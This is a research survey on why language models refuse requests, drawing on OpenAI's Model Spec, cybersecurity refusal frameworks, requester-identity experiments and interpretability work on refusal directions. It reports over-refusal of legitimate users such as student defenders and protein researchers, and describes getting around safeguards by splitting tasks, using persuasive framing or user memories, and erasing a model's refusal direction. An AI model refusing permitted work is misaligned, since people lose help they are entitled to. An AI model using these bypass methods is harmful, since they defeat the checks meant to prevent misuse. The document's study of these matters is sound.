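The models that compute the reward receive only the prompt and the final reply, not the reasoning or the activations, so a good reply gets the same reward whatever led to it. Suppose 100 training prompts call for a partial answer, and 95 of them also sound suspicious. A model that learns to give partial answers when the user seems suspicious will do well on 95 of them, while one that learns to do so when details would be dangerous will do well on all 100. Only five prompts favour the second model, and a real model might easily learn a mixture. On new prompts from the same source, the two models would be hard to tell apart.

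The supervised stage trains the reasoning directly, but this also leaves the reason for refusing unclear. In one published training example, a user asks whether they could pay for some gum and walk out with earbuds in their bag. The reasoning that the model learns to imitate classifies this as a request for actionable instructions for theft, then adds that stealing is wrong. The reply declines, mentions the ethical and legal problems, and suggests saving up. The refusal could be because the user seems to be planning a theft, because the advice might help, or because giving it would mean taking part. Examples like this teach a model to cite the content of a request even when the user's intent is plain, so a later refusal that cites the content is only weak evidence that the content was the reason.

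OpenAI (2025) describes how it wants its models to behave in a public document called the Model Spec, and acknowledges there that its production models don't yet fully reflect it. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, call the document a "north star" and present tests of how well models follow it. Even a model that passed every test could be giving the right replies for reasons other than the ones OpenAI intended.

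### When the user states a harmful aim

Under the safe-completion policy, a model should refuse someone who says they want to blow up a building, even if they ask only for general information. Since $s$ measures compliance with the whole policy, this rule affects the reward. A paragraph on how demolition crews work should score well as a reply to a student but badly as a reply to someone who has stated that goal. OpenAI's training therefore still rewards a model for noticing what the user wants.

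The risk reading can't explain this rule, but the intent reading can. If the user is certainly malicious, then $p$ is 1 and refusing deprives no benign requester of a benefit, so even a tiny $H$ justifies refusing. The complicity reading can explain the rule too. To tell the readings apart, we need a case in which the information is useless to the wrongdoer, so that $H$ is zero.

Under the Model Spec, a model should refuse a user who asks for help building a spherical bomb with a radius of one metre and wants its volume in order to buy enough explosives. If another user simply asks for the volume of a spherical bomb of that size, the model should give it (about 4.2 cubic metres) with a short note about safety. The answer is school geometry, so withholding it protects practically nobody.

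OpenAI's rule is that a model should refuse a user who indicates illicit intent because "helping would be an implicit endorsement of the illicit behavior", even if it would have given the same information in another context. This is a version of the complicity reading, though endorsing a wrong is slightly different from taking part in it. If endorsement were the only problem, the model could condemn the bomb and still do the calculation. But OpenAI counts that reply as a violation because it "denies the intent but helps anyway", so it seems to object to the help itself.

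In another example, a user writes that they want to shoot someone but doesn't ask for anything. This is about as clear a sign of harmful intent as a model could get, but OpenAI still wants the model to keep talking with the user, without helping with the shooting, and to suggest that they speak to someone they trust. OpenAI counts a bare refusal as a minor fault.

Under the same rule, if the user's intent is unclear and nothing else forbids the answer, the model should normally assume good intentions and help. It should never ask about the user's intent to decide whether to refuse. So if a model follows these rules and refuses someone who has given no sign of a harmful aim, the reason should be the content they asked for.

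Under a separate rule on hazardous content, the model should not give detailed, actionable steps for activities that could seriously hurt people, whatever the context. For instance, it may describe methamphetamine and its dangers in general terms, but it must not give a precise recipe, even to someone with a historical interest. This rule fits the risk reading, and so does one of its exceptions. A model may translate or summarise restricted material that the user supplies, on the grounds that someone who already has it gains little from a translation. Someone who cared mainly about complicity might be unconvinced by that argument, as George was by the older chemist's.

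Under OpenAI's rule on political persuasion, a model can refuse an honest person without doubting them. In OpenAI's example, a man describes himself and asks the model to change his mind about a candidate. The model should give him general arguments but none tailored to him. OpenAI explains that otherwise anyone could get tailored propaganda by pretending to be the person they wanted to manipulate. The model therefore chooses one answer for everyone who might send that message.

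The document isn't perfectly consistent. In one example under the rule on hazardous content, a user asks how to produce more of a pathogen from a tiny sample. The model should refuse flatly, and OpenAI comments that this is appropriate "for malicious intent". OpenAI has blacked out part of the question, which may have stated the user's aim. If it didn't, whoever wrote the comment inferred malice from the content, as models do according to the intent reading.

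These rules come from the October 2025 version of the document, which OpenAI revised in December 2025 and August 2026. The changes listed in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* are mostly about other topics, such as teenagers and false premises. Apart from unspecified minor edits, the notes list no changes to the rules on intent or hazardous content.

### Deciding by technical content

Some researchers would ignore stated intent when deciding whether a model should refuse, at least in cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders often need the same help. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) opens with a request to search an organisation's cloud storage for files that might contain passwords, copy them and delete the logs. Three leading models refused when the request had one preamble and complied when it had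 another, although the requested action was the same. An attacker can easily leave out an incriminating preamble.

They propose deciding by five properties of the request itself. Security experts rated prompts on each property while deliberately ignoring any stated purpose.

| Property | What it measures | Rating of the password request |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive action contribution | How much of an attack the model would carry out | Meaningful |
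| Offensive risk | The harm that could follow, assuming the requester is an attacker | Medium |
| Technical complexity | The expertise the model would supply | Low to moderate |
| Defensive benefit | How much the help could improve someone's security | Limited |
| Expected frequency for legitimate users | How often honest users would ask for this | Low |

In terms of the decision rule, contribution, risk and complexity together estimate $H$. Defensive benefit and frequency estimate how much good the help would do across all honest users. Linder and colleagues leave out $p$ because they don't think a request alone can reliably reveal intent.

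Their use of frequency still brings in some of $p$, though. They treat a rare request as a weak sign of malice, while noting that many legitimate tasks, such as renewing a certificate, are also rare. They suggest that a future version could include how often attackers make the request, because the ratio of offensive to defensive use may matter more than defensive use alone. This ratio gives the share of senders who are malicious, so a policy could use it without judging any particular requester.

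Two nearly identical prompts show how such a policy might work. Both ask how to make software run automatically, one when a user logs in to a Windows computer and the other when a specialised network device starts. Standard classifications of attack techniques put them in the same category. The experts rated the Windows request as low risk and quite common among honest users, and the network request as medium risk, uncommon and requiring expert knowledge. A developer could have a model answer the Windows request and refuse the network request without the model forming any opinion of the requester.

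Under the strictest policy they illustrate, a model helps only if the offensive risk is low and the defensive benefit is at least moderate. It would help a self-declared attacker whose request met both conditions. Under the Model Spec, the model should refuse the same person if they say the help is for an attack. A policy based purely on content doesn't count complicity as a reason to refuse, and someone who thinks George had a reason to turn down the job may see that as a defect.

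The framework has practical problems as well. The experts sometimes disagreed, for example over how much expertise a task required, and the team hasn't yet worked out how to rate prompts automatically. More seriously, the framework applies to only one request at a time. An attacker can divide a job into pieces that each look harmless. Linder and colleagues report that this happened in GTG-1002, an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025. Detecting this requires looking at several requests together and working out their purpose, which is close to working out what the user wants.

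### Flagged and verified users

OpenAI still uses the output-centred method. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) measures safety on difficult prompts mainly by the safe-completion rate, the share of replies and actions that OpenAI's policies allow. Astra handled harmful requests more safely than its predecessors and refused fewer harmless ones.

But OpenAI also tests whether Astra can recognise implicit signs of harmful intent in conversations about violence and self-harm where no single message reveals that intent. It has also trained Astra to refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk, so Astra could refuse a flagged user's prompt but answer the same prompt from someone else. This is the clearest example here of a developer training a model to refuse partly because of who is asking. Even so, the judgment about the user might come from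 whatever system raised the flag, and Astra could be following a stricter setting without forming any view of the user.

OpenAI also loosens its restrictions for some users. According to its *Changelog*, in August 2026 it began offering approved defenders two levels of access, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, for security work that a system's owner has explicitly authorised. According to *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI limits Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers at first, and then to defenders with Daybreak Blue. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to interfere with legitimate work more than it ultimately wants.

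Approved users can get help that others can't. OpenAI calls this wider access, which could mean that the model refuses them less, that separate filters let more through, or both. OpenAI also warns that its monitoring may stop legitimate tasks by mistake, including some that seem unrelated to cybersecurity. In those cases, the block doesn't reflect a judgment by the model about the request or the requester, and the model might have helped.

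A developer can relax refusals for verified users without implying that the other people it refuses are malicious. Suppose one in 1,000 people who ask a public service for help with a security flaw is an attacker, compared with one in 100,000 approved defenders. If the developer refuses groups in which more than one in 10,000 people are attackers, it makes sense to help the defenders and refuse the public. The developer knows that 999 of every 1,000 people refused are honest, so an honest researcher without approval has no reason to feel accused. Approval changes the outcome because it puts a person in a group with a smaller share of attackers, while the content and its dangers stay the same. This conflicts with the pure risk reading, on which it shouldn't matter who asks.

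## Do refusals change when the requester changes but the request does not?

Several studies from 2026 changed the requester but kept the request the same, to test whether a refusal means the model thinks the requester is malicious. In most of them, the information about the requester is a line of text that the model can't check, so the model could be reacting to the person or just to the words.

### Students who said they were authorised

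*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale et al., 2026) analysed 2,390 messages that students sent to language models during the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. All the students were defending, so every refusal turned away someone with a legitimate purpose. The three models, all from 2024, were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B. They refused 12.2% of the messages overall, with Claude refusing most often (19.5%) and Llama least often (6.6%).

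The models refused 30.5% of messages that contained one of eleven words associated with attacks, such as "exploit", "payload" or "shell", and 11.2% of the rest, a ratio of 2.72. The two groups of messages probably differed in subject as well as vocabulary, because the students wrote them for whatever they were doing at the time, although the team calls the other messages semantically equivalent. The words also can't explain most of the refusals, since the published rates imply that about 118 messages contained one of them and that those messages account for only about 36 of the 291 refusals.

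Some students added that they were on the blue team (the defenders) or that the work was for a sanctioned competition. The models refused messages with such a statement more often (21.8%) than those without one (11.6%). They refused 50% of messages that contained both a statement of authorisation and an attack word, though judging by the published rates, there were only about ten of these.

Campbell and colleagues tested whether the statements themselves were responsible by rewriting messages to leave them out while keeping the technical content. The refusal rate for those tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%, a difference of roughly ten refusals. However, they describe rewriting the messages that models had refused. Models don't always give the same answer twice, so some of those messages might have succeeded on a second attempt with no changes, and the team doesn't report trying that.

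The measure of refusal is also rough. Software counted a reply as a refusal if it contained any phrase from a set list. One phrase was "could be used for", which might appear in a warning within a helpful answer. Three of the researchers checked 200 replies by hand and found refusals in 35%, while the software found them in 50%. If replies about exploits contain more warnings than replies about firewalls, these miscounts would exaggerate the effect of the attack words.

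### Distrust or wording?

If the authorisation result is real, distrust of the speaker could explain it. People who try to trick models often pretend to be security researchers, so a model might learn that such claims are more common among attackers. A claim of authorisation could then raise the model's estimate of malicious intent enough to make it refuse. Campbell and colleagues suggest an explanation of this kind, which fits the intent reading.

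They also suggest that a justification marks the request as sensitive, in which case the model could refuse without thinking any worse of the student. "Blue team" shows that the message is about attacks on computers, which the model may treat as a more dangerous subject. Or the phrase may resemble text that the model learned to refuse, as "Tell me how to" may have led o3 to refuse one of the two pyrotechnic prompts.

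One rewritten message suggests that Llama was reacting to wording. A student asked for a program that would try default passwords on every web application on a network, and said it was for a competition try-out "to train our cyber athletes". Llama refused. The rewritten message described a cybersecurity challenge and gave the purpose as "to enhance our skills", and Llama answered. The second message claims much the same innocent purpose and offers no more proof of it, so it's hard to see why a model that distrusted the first requester would trust the second.

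The team also tried to predict which messages the models would refuse. A classifier that used a numerical summary of each message's meaning scored 0.827, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A second classifier, which used only whether a message contained attack words or a statement of authorisation, scored 0.572. Campbell and colleagues conclude that models react to how close a message's meaning is to that of harmful requests, rather than to particular words. But the second classifier was bound to score poorly overall, because few messages contained either feature.

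A better experiment would send the same message, including "I'm authorised to do this", once from an account the system has verified and once from an anonymous one, so that only the model's reason to believe the message changes. If models refuse because they distrust the speaker, verification should remove the extra refusals. If they are reacting to the phrase, they should refuse both accounts about equally often.

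*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested part of this question by asking models about protein design, in one version with a system prompt that vouched for the user. The system prompt, which contains standing instructions from whoever deploys the model, described the user as a credentialed researcher doing approved work. With this description, Claude Sonnet 4.6's refusal rate on the harmless questions rose from 41.7% to 61.7%, and Claude Opus 4.7's rose from 91.7% to 100%. Three models from other developers refused fewer than 5% of all the questions with or without this description.

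Distrust of people who vouch for themselves can't easily explain this result, so it supports the explanation that refusals depend on wording. But each rate comes from only twelve questions, each asked five times, and the confidence intervals for Sonnet's two rates overlap. Most of the Claude refusals were blocks by Anthropic's content filter, so the added words may have affected the filter rather than the model.

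*SudoBench* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) used verification that a user can't fake. It gave ten models 135 pairs of office tasks. Both tasks in a pair made the same request, but the surrounding software reported different facts, such as whether it had verified a memo's author or which files the user could access. The model was supposed to carry out one task and refuse the other. Without this information, the models carried out both tasks in 55% of pairs. With the information and instructions on how to use it, they carried out both in about 14%. Models therefore respond to the requester's authority when they can see it.

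However, verification did little to help authorised users. On average, models failed to complete 37% to 39% of the authorised tasks whether or not they had the extra information. Some of these failures weren't refusals, but when a model gave a reason, it was most often that the material was sensitive, such as personnel data. This fits the risk reading better than distrust of the user. Refusals to unauthorised users aren't strong evidence of distrust either. A consultant who asks for a file they aren't allowed to see may have forgotten the rules, and a model can refuse without assuming malice.

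### The same requests from 280 people

In *User awareness in frontier models*, published by the research organisation Transluce in August 2026, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues sent Claude Sonnet 5 the same 100 borderline requests under each of 280 identities. One request asked how to create a convincing hoax for educational purposes. The identities were split equally among well-known people in AI, invented people with the same employers, celebrities from other fields, and invented members of the American public. Claude was given the user's email address and, in the main experiment, a short note with their name and job, as it might be in Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code.

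GPT-5.5 scored the replies without seeing who had asked. It scored separately whether Claude refused outright, whether Claude provided the substance of what the user wanted, and whether Claude was suspicious, for instance by questioning the user's motives or demanding a justification before helping.

On average, Claude refused well-known AI figures outright about as often as it refused the general public, but its suspicion and helpfulness changed for particular people. With Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, it was suspicious 7.3 percentage points less often and gave substantive help 8.1 points more often. With the linguist Emily Bender, a prominent critic of language models, it was suspicious 14 points more often and gave such help 13 points less often.

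Chance typically moves one identity's suspicion score by about 2.8 points, so Bender's shift is much too large to be chance. Askell's is less certain. Suspicion dropped 11 points with her published email address but only 3.3 with an address the team constructed, and 3.3 is close to what chance would produce. After correcting for chance, the standard deviation of suspicion scores was about 3.5 points among the famous AI people and 1 point among the public. For refusal rates, it was about 2.3 points among the famous AI people and 1.8 among the public. Among the famous AI people, who the user was therefore seems to have affected suspicion more than refusals.

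The suspicion score is not evidence that refusals express suspicion, because the judge had instructions to count every refusal as suspicious. If the number of refusals stays the same, the score can change only through the requests that Claude answers. Suppose Claude refuses 20 of one person's 100 requests, answers 10 in a guarded way, and answers 70 freely. The suspicion score is 30%. If someone else gets the same 20 refusals but only 3 guarded answers, the score is 23%. For an individual such as Bender, some of the extra suspicion could also come from extra refusals, since refusal rates were found to be similar only on average across the group.

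The results may mean that Claude considers some borderline requests too dangerous to answer for anyone and will answer others for everyone, with its view of the user affecting only how much it says and how cautiously. Zhong and colleagues looked for requests that Claude treated differently for famous AI people. After allowing for how often it refused each person overall, they found a reliable difference in refusals for only one request in 100, which supports this interpretation and fits the risk reading well. The guarded answers, some of which are partial refusals, fit the intent reading more closely.

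Another possible explanation is that content filters produced many of the refusals. Zhong and colleagues counted blocked replies as refusals, and took their requests from the hard part of a collection called OR-Bench. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that on the same part, a filter blocked 17.4% of prompts to Claude Opus 5, and the model itself refused another 6.2%. If Sonnet 5's filter is similar and ignores names, most of the refusals would have stayed the same however much the requester's identity affected the model's own decisions.

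It is also unclear whether Claude's wariness towards Bender had anything to do with malice. Nothing suggests that she would misuse advice about hoaxes, and a model might answer a critic more cautiously because it expects the critic to publicise its mistakes. Guarded behaviour towards a person is therefore weaker evidence that the model suspects malice than it looks.

The findings about individuals didn't fully replicate when the team repeated the experiment with GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese developer Zhipu. Famous AI people as a group again got more substantive help and less suspicion, but the team found no significant shifts in suspicion for particular people. GLM-5.2 received the identities in an ordinary system prompt instead of through Claude Code, so either the model or the setting could explain the difference.

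### When the requester is part of the request

Sometimes changing the requester also changes what the answer would do. In *PowerBench*, Martorell, Brau and colleagues (2026) gave 24 models requests for help with gaining power, taking it from someone else, or both. Rewriting the requests so that the user claimed to be an AI agent roughly doubled the odds of refusal, which would raise a refusal rate of 10% to about 18%. For control requests that models tend to refuse but that don't shift anybody's power, the same change raised the odds by a factor of 1.43.

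Distrust of AI agents may explain some of this difference. But giving an agent the power it asks for makes an AI system more powerful, which may be worse than making a person more powerful, so a model that cared only about consequences could reasonably refuse the agent more often. The control requests are a fairer test of distrust because granting them leaves everyone's power unchanged. The difference was smaller for those requests, but still present.

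In the same study, the size of the possible harm mattered more than the user's position. When a user wanted to take power from others, models refused 13.8% of requests if the target was an individual and 41.3% if it was a society. Whether the user was a newcomer, established or already dominant made no detectable difference within any single type of request, but it had a modest effect when Martorell and colleagues combined the three types that involve power.

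*Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor* (2026) found that models refused less often when the speaker of a joke was blind, with an average effect of −15.6%. Claude refused more often, by 20%, when the speaker was straight and the target was bisexual. The paper interprets the stricter treatment of privileged speakers as confusing identity with harmful intent. But a joke that is friendly from a member of a group can be demeaning from an outsider, so changing the speaker may change the joke's harm as well as the likely motive.

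### Changing the danger instead

In their main experiment, Weidener and colleagues instead made the request more dangerous while keeping its purpose legitimate. They wrote 47 sets of three prompts. Each set covers the same kind of protein-design work on a harmless human protein, a protein from a serious pathogen, and a protein that is a toxin or comes from an especially dangerous organism. The table shows how often some of the models refused.

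| Model | Human protein | Serious pathogen | Toxin or especially dangerous organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 54.0% | 81.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.3% | 91.5% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 51.9% | 87.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 97.0% | 95.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| 18 models combined | 20.0% | 33.6% | 41.8% |

Grok's results are close to what we would expect if refusals depended on risk. Kimi refused nearly everything and Llama almost nothing, so their refusals depended little on danger. An interest in toxins could also make someone look suspicious, but that can't easily explain refusals about harmless human proteins. Anthropic's models refused 10.1% of requests to predict the structure of a harmless human protein, but 83.6% of requests to design an enzyme. A design is closer to something a person could make and use, so refusals seem to depend on what the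 answer would let someone do, even when the protein is harmless.

The danger that triggers a refusal isn't always real. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) compared 61 routine tasks adapted from published research with 46 tasks that concealed a hazard, usually in an attached file. One routine task involved designing molecules that bind to a cobra toxin, as an antivenom developer might. One hazardous task was a request for help producing a protein, and only the attached sequence showed that the protein was toxic.

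Wintermute and colleagues tested 16 combinations of model and agent software. These refused between 7% and 74% of the routine tasks and between 1% and 62% of the concealed hazards, and nearly all refused the routine tasks more often than the hazards. The two rates were closely correlated across the combinations (0.91), which the team attributes to a shared sensitivity to the surface text. A researcher whose work involves the word "toxin" may therefore get a refusal that doesn't depend on their intentions or on how dangerous the work is.

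Most of these refusals also came from filters. OpenAI's filter blocked GPT-5.5 on 40% of the routine tasks, and the model itself refused only another 4%. The low refusal rates for concealed hazards don't show that models are indifferent to danger, since a model can't refuse because of a toxin it hasn't noticed. When asked to judge whether a task was safe, GPT-5.5 and Grok correctly refused 14.5% to 19.6% of the concealed hazards, compared with 13% when asked to perform the task. Wintermute and colleagues treat this improvement as preliminary because filters blocked so many attempts.

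### What a model remembers about a user

*When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found a larger effect of the requester than the experiments with names did. The researchers sent harmful requests to five models, with and without memories of earlier, innocent conversations with the user. The memories made all five more likely to give a harmful reply, by at least 15.8% relative to the version without memories. In the most affected system, the rate of harmful replies more than tripled, from 9% to about 31%.

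If refusals depended only on how risky the request was, the memories shouldn't have mattered, because the requests were the same. Guo and colleagues argue that the memories made the user's intent look innocent. The effect depended on what the memories were about, which counts against the explanation that extra text of any kind weakens refusals.

The memories may also have changed how the models understood the request, which is harder to rule out. A model might answer a dangerous question because it mistook it for an innocent one on a similar subject, without changing its opinion of the user. In one small model, memories moved the activations for harmful requests towards those for harmless ones. The team describes this as a change in perceived intent, but their harmful and harmless examples also differed in content, so the measurement can't distinguish a change in how the model saw the user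 from a change in how it saw the request.

The team also had an agent add a reminder not to use personal details to justify unsafe requests. On GPT-4o-mini, this reduced harmful replies by 19% to 32%, depending on the memory software. In two of the three systems, the rate of harmful replies fell below the rate without memories, so the reminder probably made the model more cautious in general as well as counteracting the memories. The user histories were partly synthetic, and real ones might have a different effect.

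### Comparing the results with the predictions

Grok's responses to the protein prompts contradict the view that models refuse only because they think the requester is malicious, unless a legitimate-sounding question about a toxin is enough to make someone look malicious. The authorisation results fit that view only if models treat a claim of good purpose as evidence of a bad purpose.

The risk reading fits the outright refusals in the Transluce study and the results on the authorised office tasks well. It fits less well with the control requests from AI agents and the guarded answers, where the amount of help changed even though the content stayed nearly the same. The effect of memories also counts against it if the models understood the requests in the same way with and without them.

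These experiments barely test the complicity reading, because no requester announced a crime or otherwise made it clear that helping would assist a wrong. The studies also omit the remaining test, in which someone with a stated harmful aim asks for something harmless.

Changing the protein moved Grok's refusal rate by 79 points, while changing the name of a famous AI user typically moved Claude's by 2 or 3. This gap doesn't show that danger matters far more than the requester, because a toxin's name is much stronger evidence of danger than a person's name is of intent. A fair comparison would change the requester as drastically as Weidener and colleagues changed the protein, for example from a vaccine researcher to someone who says they want to start an outbreak.

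## Does a model refuse only what it judges harmful?

A model may refuse more often when a protein is dangerous because it judges the protein dangerous, or because training has tied refusals directly to words like "toxin". Counting refusals can't distinguish these explanations, so researchers have looked inside models for signs of harm recognition and signs of refusal, and checked whether one can occur without the other.

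### One direction for refusal

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. As Joad and colleagues did later, they compared each model's average activations on harmful and harmless instructions, using 128 of each. A model processes text in a series of layers, and the chat format adds a few markers between the user's instruction and the model's reply. The team made the comparison at every layer for each marker, which gave one candidate direction per combination. For each model, they kept the direction that affected refusals most while changing little else.

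Adding this direction made each model refuse harmless instructions, and erasing it greatly reduced refusals of harmful ones. When a Gemma model with the direction added was asked for three health benefits of yoga, it declined to list any, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

Adding the direction may have made the model judge yoga dangerous and refuse for the reason it gave. Or it may have made the model refuse directly, and the model mentioned danger only because that is the usual reason to give. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, because the models normally refused nearly all the harmful instructions and answered the harmless ones, so a direction computed from the two groups could represent harmfulness, refusal or both.

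### Learning from a model's mistakes

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, separated a model's judgment of harm from its refusal by studying its mistakes. They sorted instructions given to chat versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 into four groups: harmful ones the model refused, harmless ones it accepted, harmless ones it refused, and harmful ones it accepted. They then checked whether the mistakes, which make up the last two groups, resembled the first group or the second.

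They did this at two positions in the text. The first was the last token (a word or piece of a word) of the user's instruction, and the second was the last token of the whole prompt, after the chat format's closing markers. The model has read the full instruction by either point, so any difference between them comes from further processing.

| Type of mistake | Closer group at the end of the instruction | Closer group at the end of the prompt |
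|---|---|---|
| Harmless instruction, refused | Accepted harmless | Refused harmful |
| Harmful instruction, accepted | Refused harmful | Accepted harmless |

Suppose a model refuses to explain how to kill a frozen computer program. Its activations at the end of the question look like those for other innocent questions, but a few tokens later they look like those for a request to build a bomb. Zhao and colleagues conclude that activations at the first position mainly represent whether the instruction is harmful, and those at the second mainly represent whether the model will refuse. They also tested neighbouring tokens, and only the last token of the instruction fitted the harmfulness pattern in all the models.

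*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, the team's forum post about the work, raises the alternative possibility that the second position also represents harmfulness, but wrongly. The model would then refuse to explain how to kill the program because it had come to misjudge the question as harmful. Grouping activations can't rule this out, so the team used steering next.

### The reply-inversion test

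The team computed a harmfulness direction from the activations at the end of the instruction, and a refusal direction from those at the end of the prompt. The two were nearly unrelated in Llama 2, with a cosine similarity of only about 0.1. But steering along either one made the models refuse harmless requests, so counting refusals couldn't show that the directions did different things.

The reply-inversion test avoids this problem by making "No" the answer for a harmless request. The prompt contains a description of what a user wants, a question about whether the request could cause harm, and an instruction to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. If steering makes the model judge a harmless request harmful, the answer should change to "Certainly". If steering only makes the model more inclined to refuse, the answer should remain "No". Zhao and colleagues give these two examples.

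| What the user wants | Answer without steering | Answer after steering along the harmfulness direction | Answer after adding the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| To make a cake | No | Certainly | No |
| To make a bomb | Certainly | No (steered towards harmless) | No |

The cake example shows that the harmfulness direction does more than favour words of refusal. The same steering that makes a model decline an ordinary request makes it answer "Certainly" here, which makes sense if the steering has changed the model's judgement of the request. In the bomb example, adding the refusal direction should have left "Certainly" in place if that direction represented harmfulness. Instead the model answered "No", which taken literally means that a request to make a bomb couldn't cause harm.

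These are tendencies rather than strict rules. When Zhao and colleagues steered models along the refusal direction, the models generally kept their original "No" for harmless requests.

A reader of the forum post objected that a model that says "No" has answered the question rather than refused, and that the refusal direction might only produce words that often appear in refusals. The team largely agreed. They said the name "refusal direction" describes the direction's effect, which is to bring out words that express refusal in whatever form the context allows, and that this may be shallower than a decision to decline. They said that without the instruction to choose between two words, a steered model sometimes ignores the question and declines, and sometimes still answers with something like "No".

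That reply leaves open whether these models have any general representation of declining to help. But it doesn't weaken the evidence about the harmfulness direction, and it helps explain the yoga refusal. The model could have refused and mentioned danger without first judging yoga dangerous.

### Harm recognition without refusal

If recognising harm and refusing are separate, a model that rarely refuses should still be able to recognise harm. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) tested this on 12 small models from four families. Each family included a model trained only to predict text, a chat model, and a version of the chat model from which other people had removed the refusal direction.

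Llorente-Saguer fitted a probe to each model with 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, then tested it on new ones. The probes had an average AUROC of 0.982. AUROC is the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen harmful prompt higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5. Removing most of the models' tendency to refuse harmful prompts changed the score by no more than 0.003, so the models still distinguished those prompts from harmless ones. The models trained only to predict text scored almost as well.

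A probe with a high AUROC can still be too unreliable to police users. When Llorente-Saguer set the threshold so that the probe flagged only 1% of harmless prompts, it missed about 20% of the harmful ones.

Zhao and colleagues found something similar when they used the activations at the end of the instruction to detect harmful requests. They tested this detector on harmful requests that Qwen2 had answered because the user presented them persuasively. It identified 75% of these as harmful, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained for the purpose. So in many of these cases, Qwen2 helped even though its activations indicated that the request was harmful.

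Llorente-Saguer also compared the harm and refusal directions in the four chat models and found an average angle of about 73 degrees. This is a cosine similarity of about 0.3, so the directions were more alike than those in Llama 2 but still far apart. This result is weaker evidence for two separate concepts than the reply-inversion test is, because Llorente-Saguer computed both directions from harmful and harmless prompts. They differed mainly in that one used the highest activations anywhere in the prompt and the other used those at the final token. Llorente-Saguer accepts that the directions could be two views of the same feature, and that a probe may find a direction the model doesn't use.

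### From recognising harm to refusing

In *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, Weng, He and colleagues (2026) traced harm detection and refusal through the layers of 18 pairs of models. Each pair had a model trained only to predict text and the chat model its developer made from it. Every layer has an attention component, which combines information from different tokens, and an MLP component, which processes each token separately. The team trained probes to detect harm from each component's output. They also measured how much each component shifted the model from words typical of compliance towards words typical of refusal.

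The early attention components carried the clearest information about harm, while the late MLP components contributed most to refusals. Turning a text predictor into a chat model strengthened the MLPs' contribution to refusal in all 18 pairs of models, but didn't systematically make harm easier to detect. The median share of that contribution from the last quarter of the layers rose from 23% before the extra training to 64% after it. This evidence suggests that developers mostly teach a model to act on harm it can already recognize.

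The same separation appears over time in six models that reason before answering. Probes could detect harm throughout the reasoning, but the strong push towards refusal appeared only just before the answer began. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) compared a multilingual model's harm direction with the change in activations that accompanies a refusal. The cosine similarity between the two did not exceed 0.1 at any layer, and the change was far larger in the late layers than in the early ones.

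A model's refusals still depend partly on the harm it has recognised, even though recognising harm and refusing are different things inside the model. When Weng and colleagues altered the output of the attention components, the model's tendency to refuse changed. Much of that change disappeared when they then reset the later MLP components to their original values.

The results for over-refusal, in which models refuse harmless requests, seem to conflict. Zhao and colleagues found that these requests look harmless in the model's internal representation at the end of the instruction, and they describe the model as internally knowing that the requests are harmless. Weng and colleagues found that such requests had higher harm scores than the harmless requests that models answered, though lower than plainly harmful requests.

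Both could be right. Suppose that, on a scale of recognised harm, a typical harmless request scores 0, a typical harmful one scores 100, and the frozen-program question scores 30. The first method counts the model as judging the question harmless, because 30 is closer to 0 than to 100. But 30 is also well above the usual score for an innocent question, and might be enough to make a cautious model refuse. In that case, it goes too far to say that the model knows the question is harmless. The model has judged it probably harmless, but refused anyway because its threshold for refusing is low.

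### What else a refusal depends on

A model's harm signal may not account for every refusal, or fully account for any one refusal. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) tested whether refusals also depend on a model's grasp of right and wrong, using 42 pairs of matched requests and the chat model OLMo-3. Reblitz-Richardson copied part of the model's activations from one request in a pair to the other, then measured how far its moral judgement and its tendency to refuse shifted toward those for the first request.

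The copied part came from a set of directions that distinguish moral from neutral texts. As Reblitz-Richardson copied more of these directions, the effect on moral judgement kept growing, but the effect on refusal levelled off at what a single harm direction could achieve. About three-quarters of what drove refusal lay outside the moral directions. Wording might account for some of that three-quarters, but the experiment doesn't identify what it consists of.

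This result is one of the few that bear on the complicity reading. If OLMo-3 refused because helping would be wrong, we would expect its refusals to draw more broadly on its moral judgement. They depend on a narrow harm signal, which fits the risk reading better. However, Llama's refusals did draw on broad moral content, and the result for Qwen was unclear. The moral directions also came from stories, fables and ethical scenarios, so they may not capture how a model represents its own part in a wrong.

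Models also decline some requests for reasons other than harm. Joad and colleagues' eleven refusal directions had similar effects when added, but erasing one gave more varied results. Erasing the direction for safety refusals nearly eliminated refusals of harmless prompts and removed most refusals on safety grounds. But the models still declined roughly 30% to 50% of requests that were too vague, that they couldn't carry out, or that treated them as human, so a single direction controls much, but not all, of what looks like refusal.

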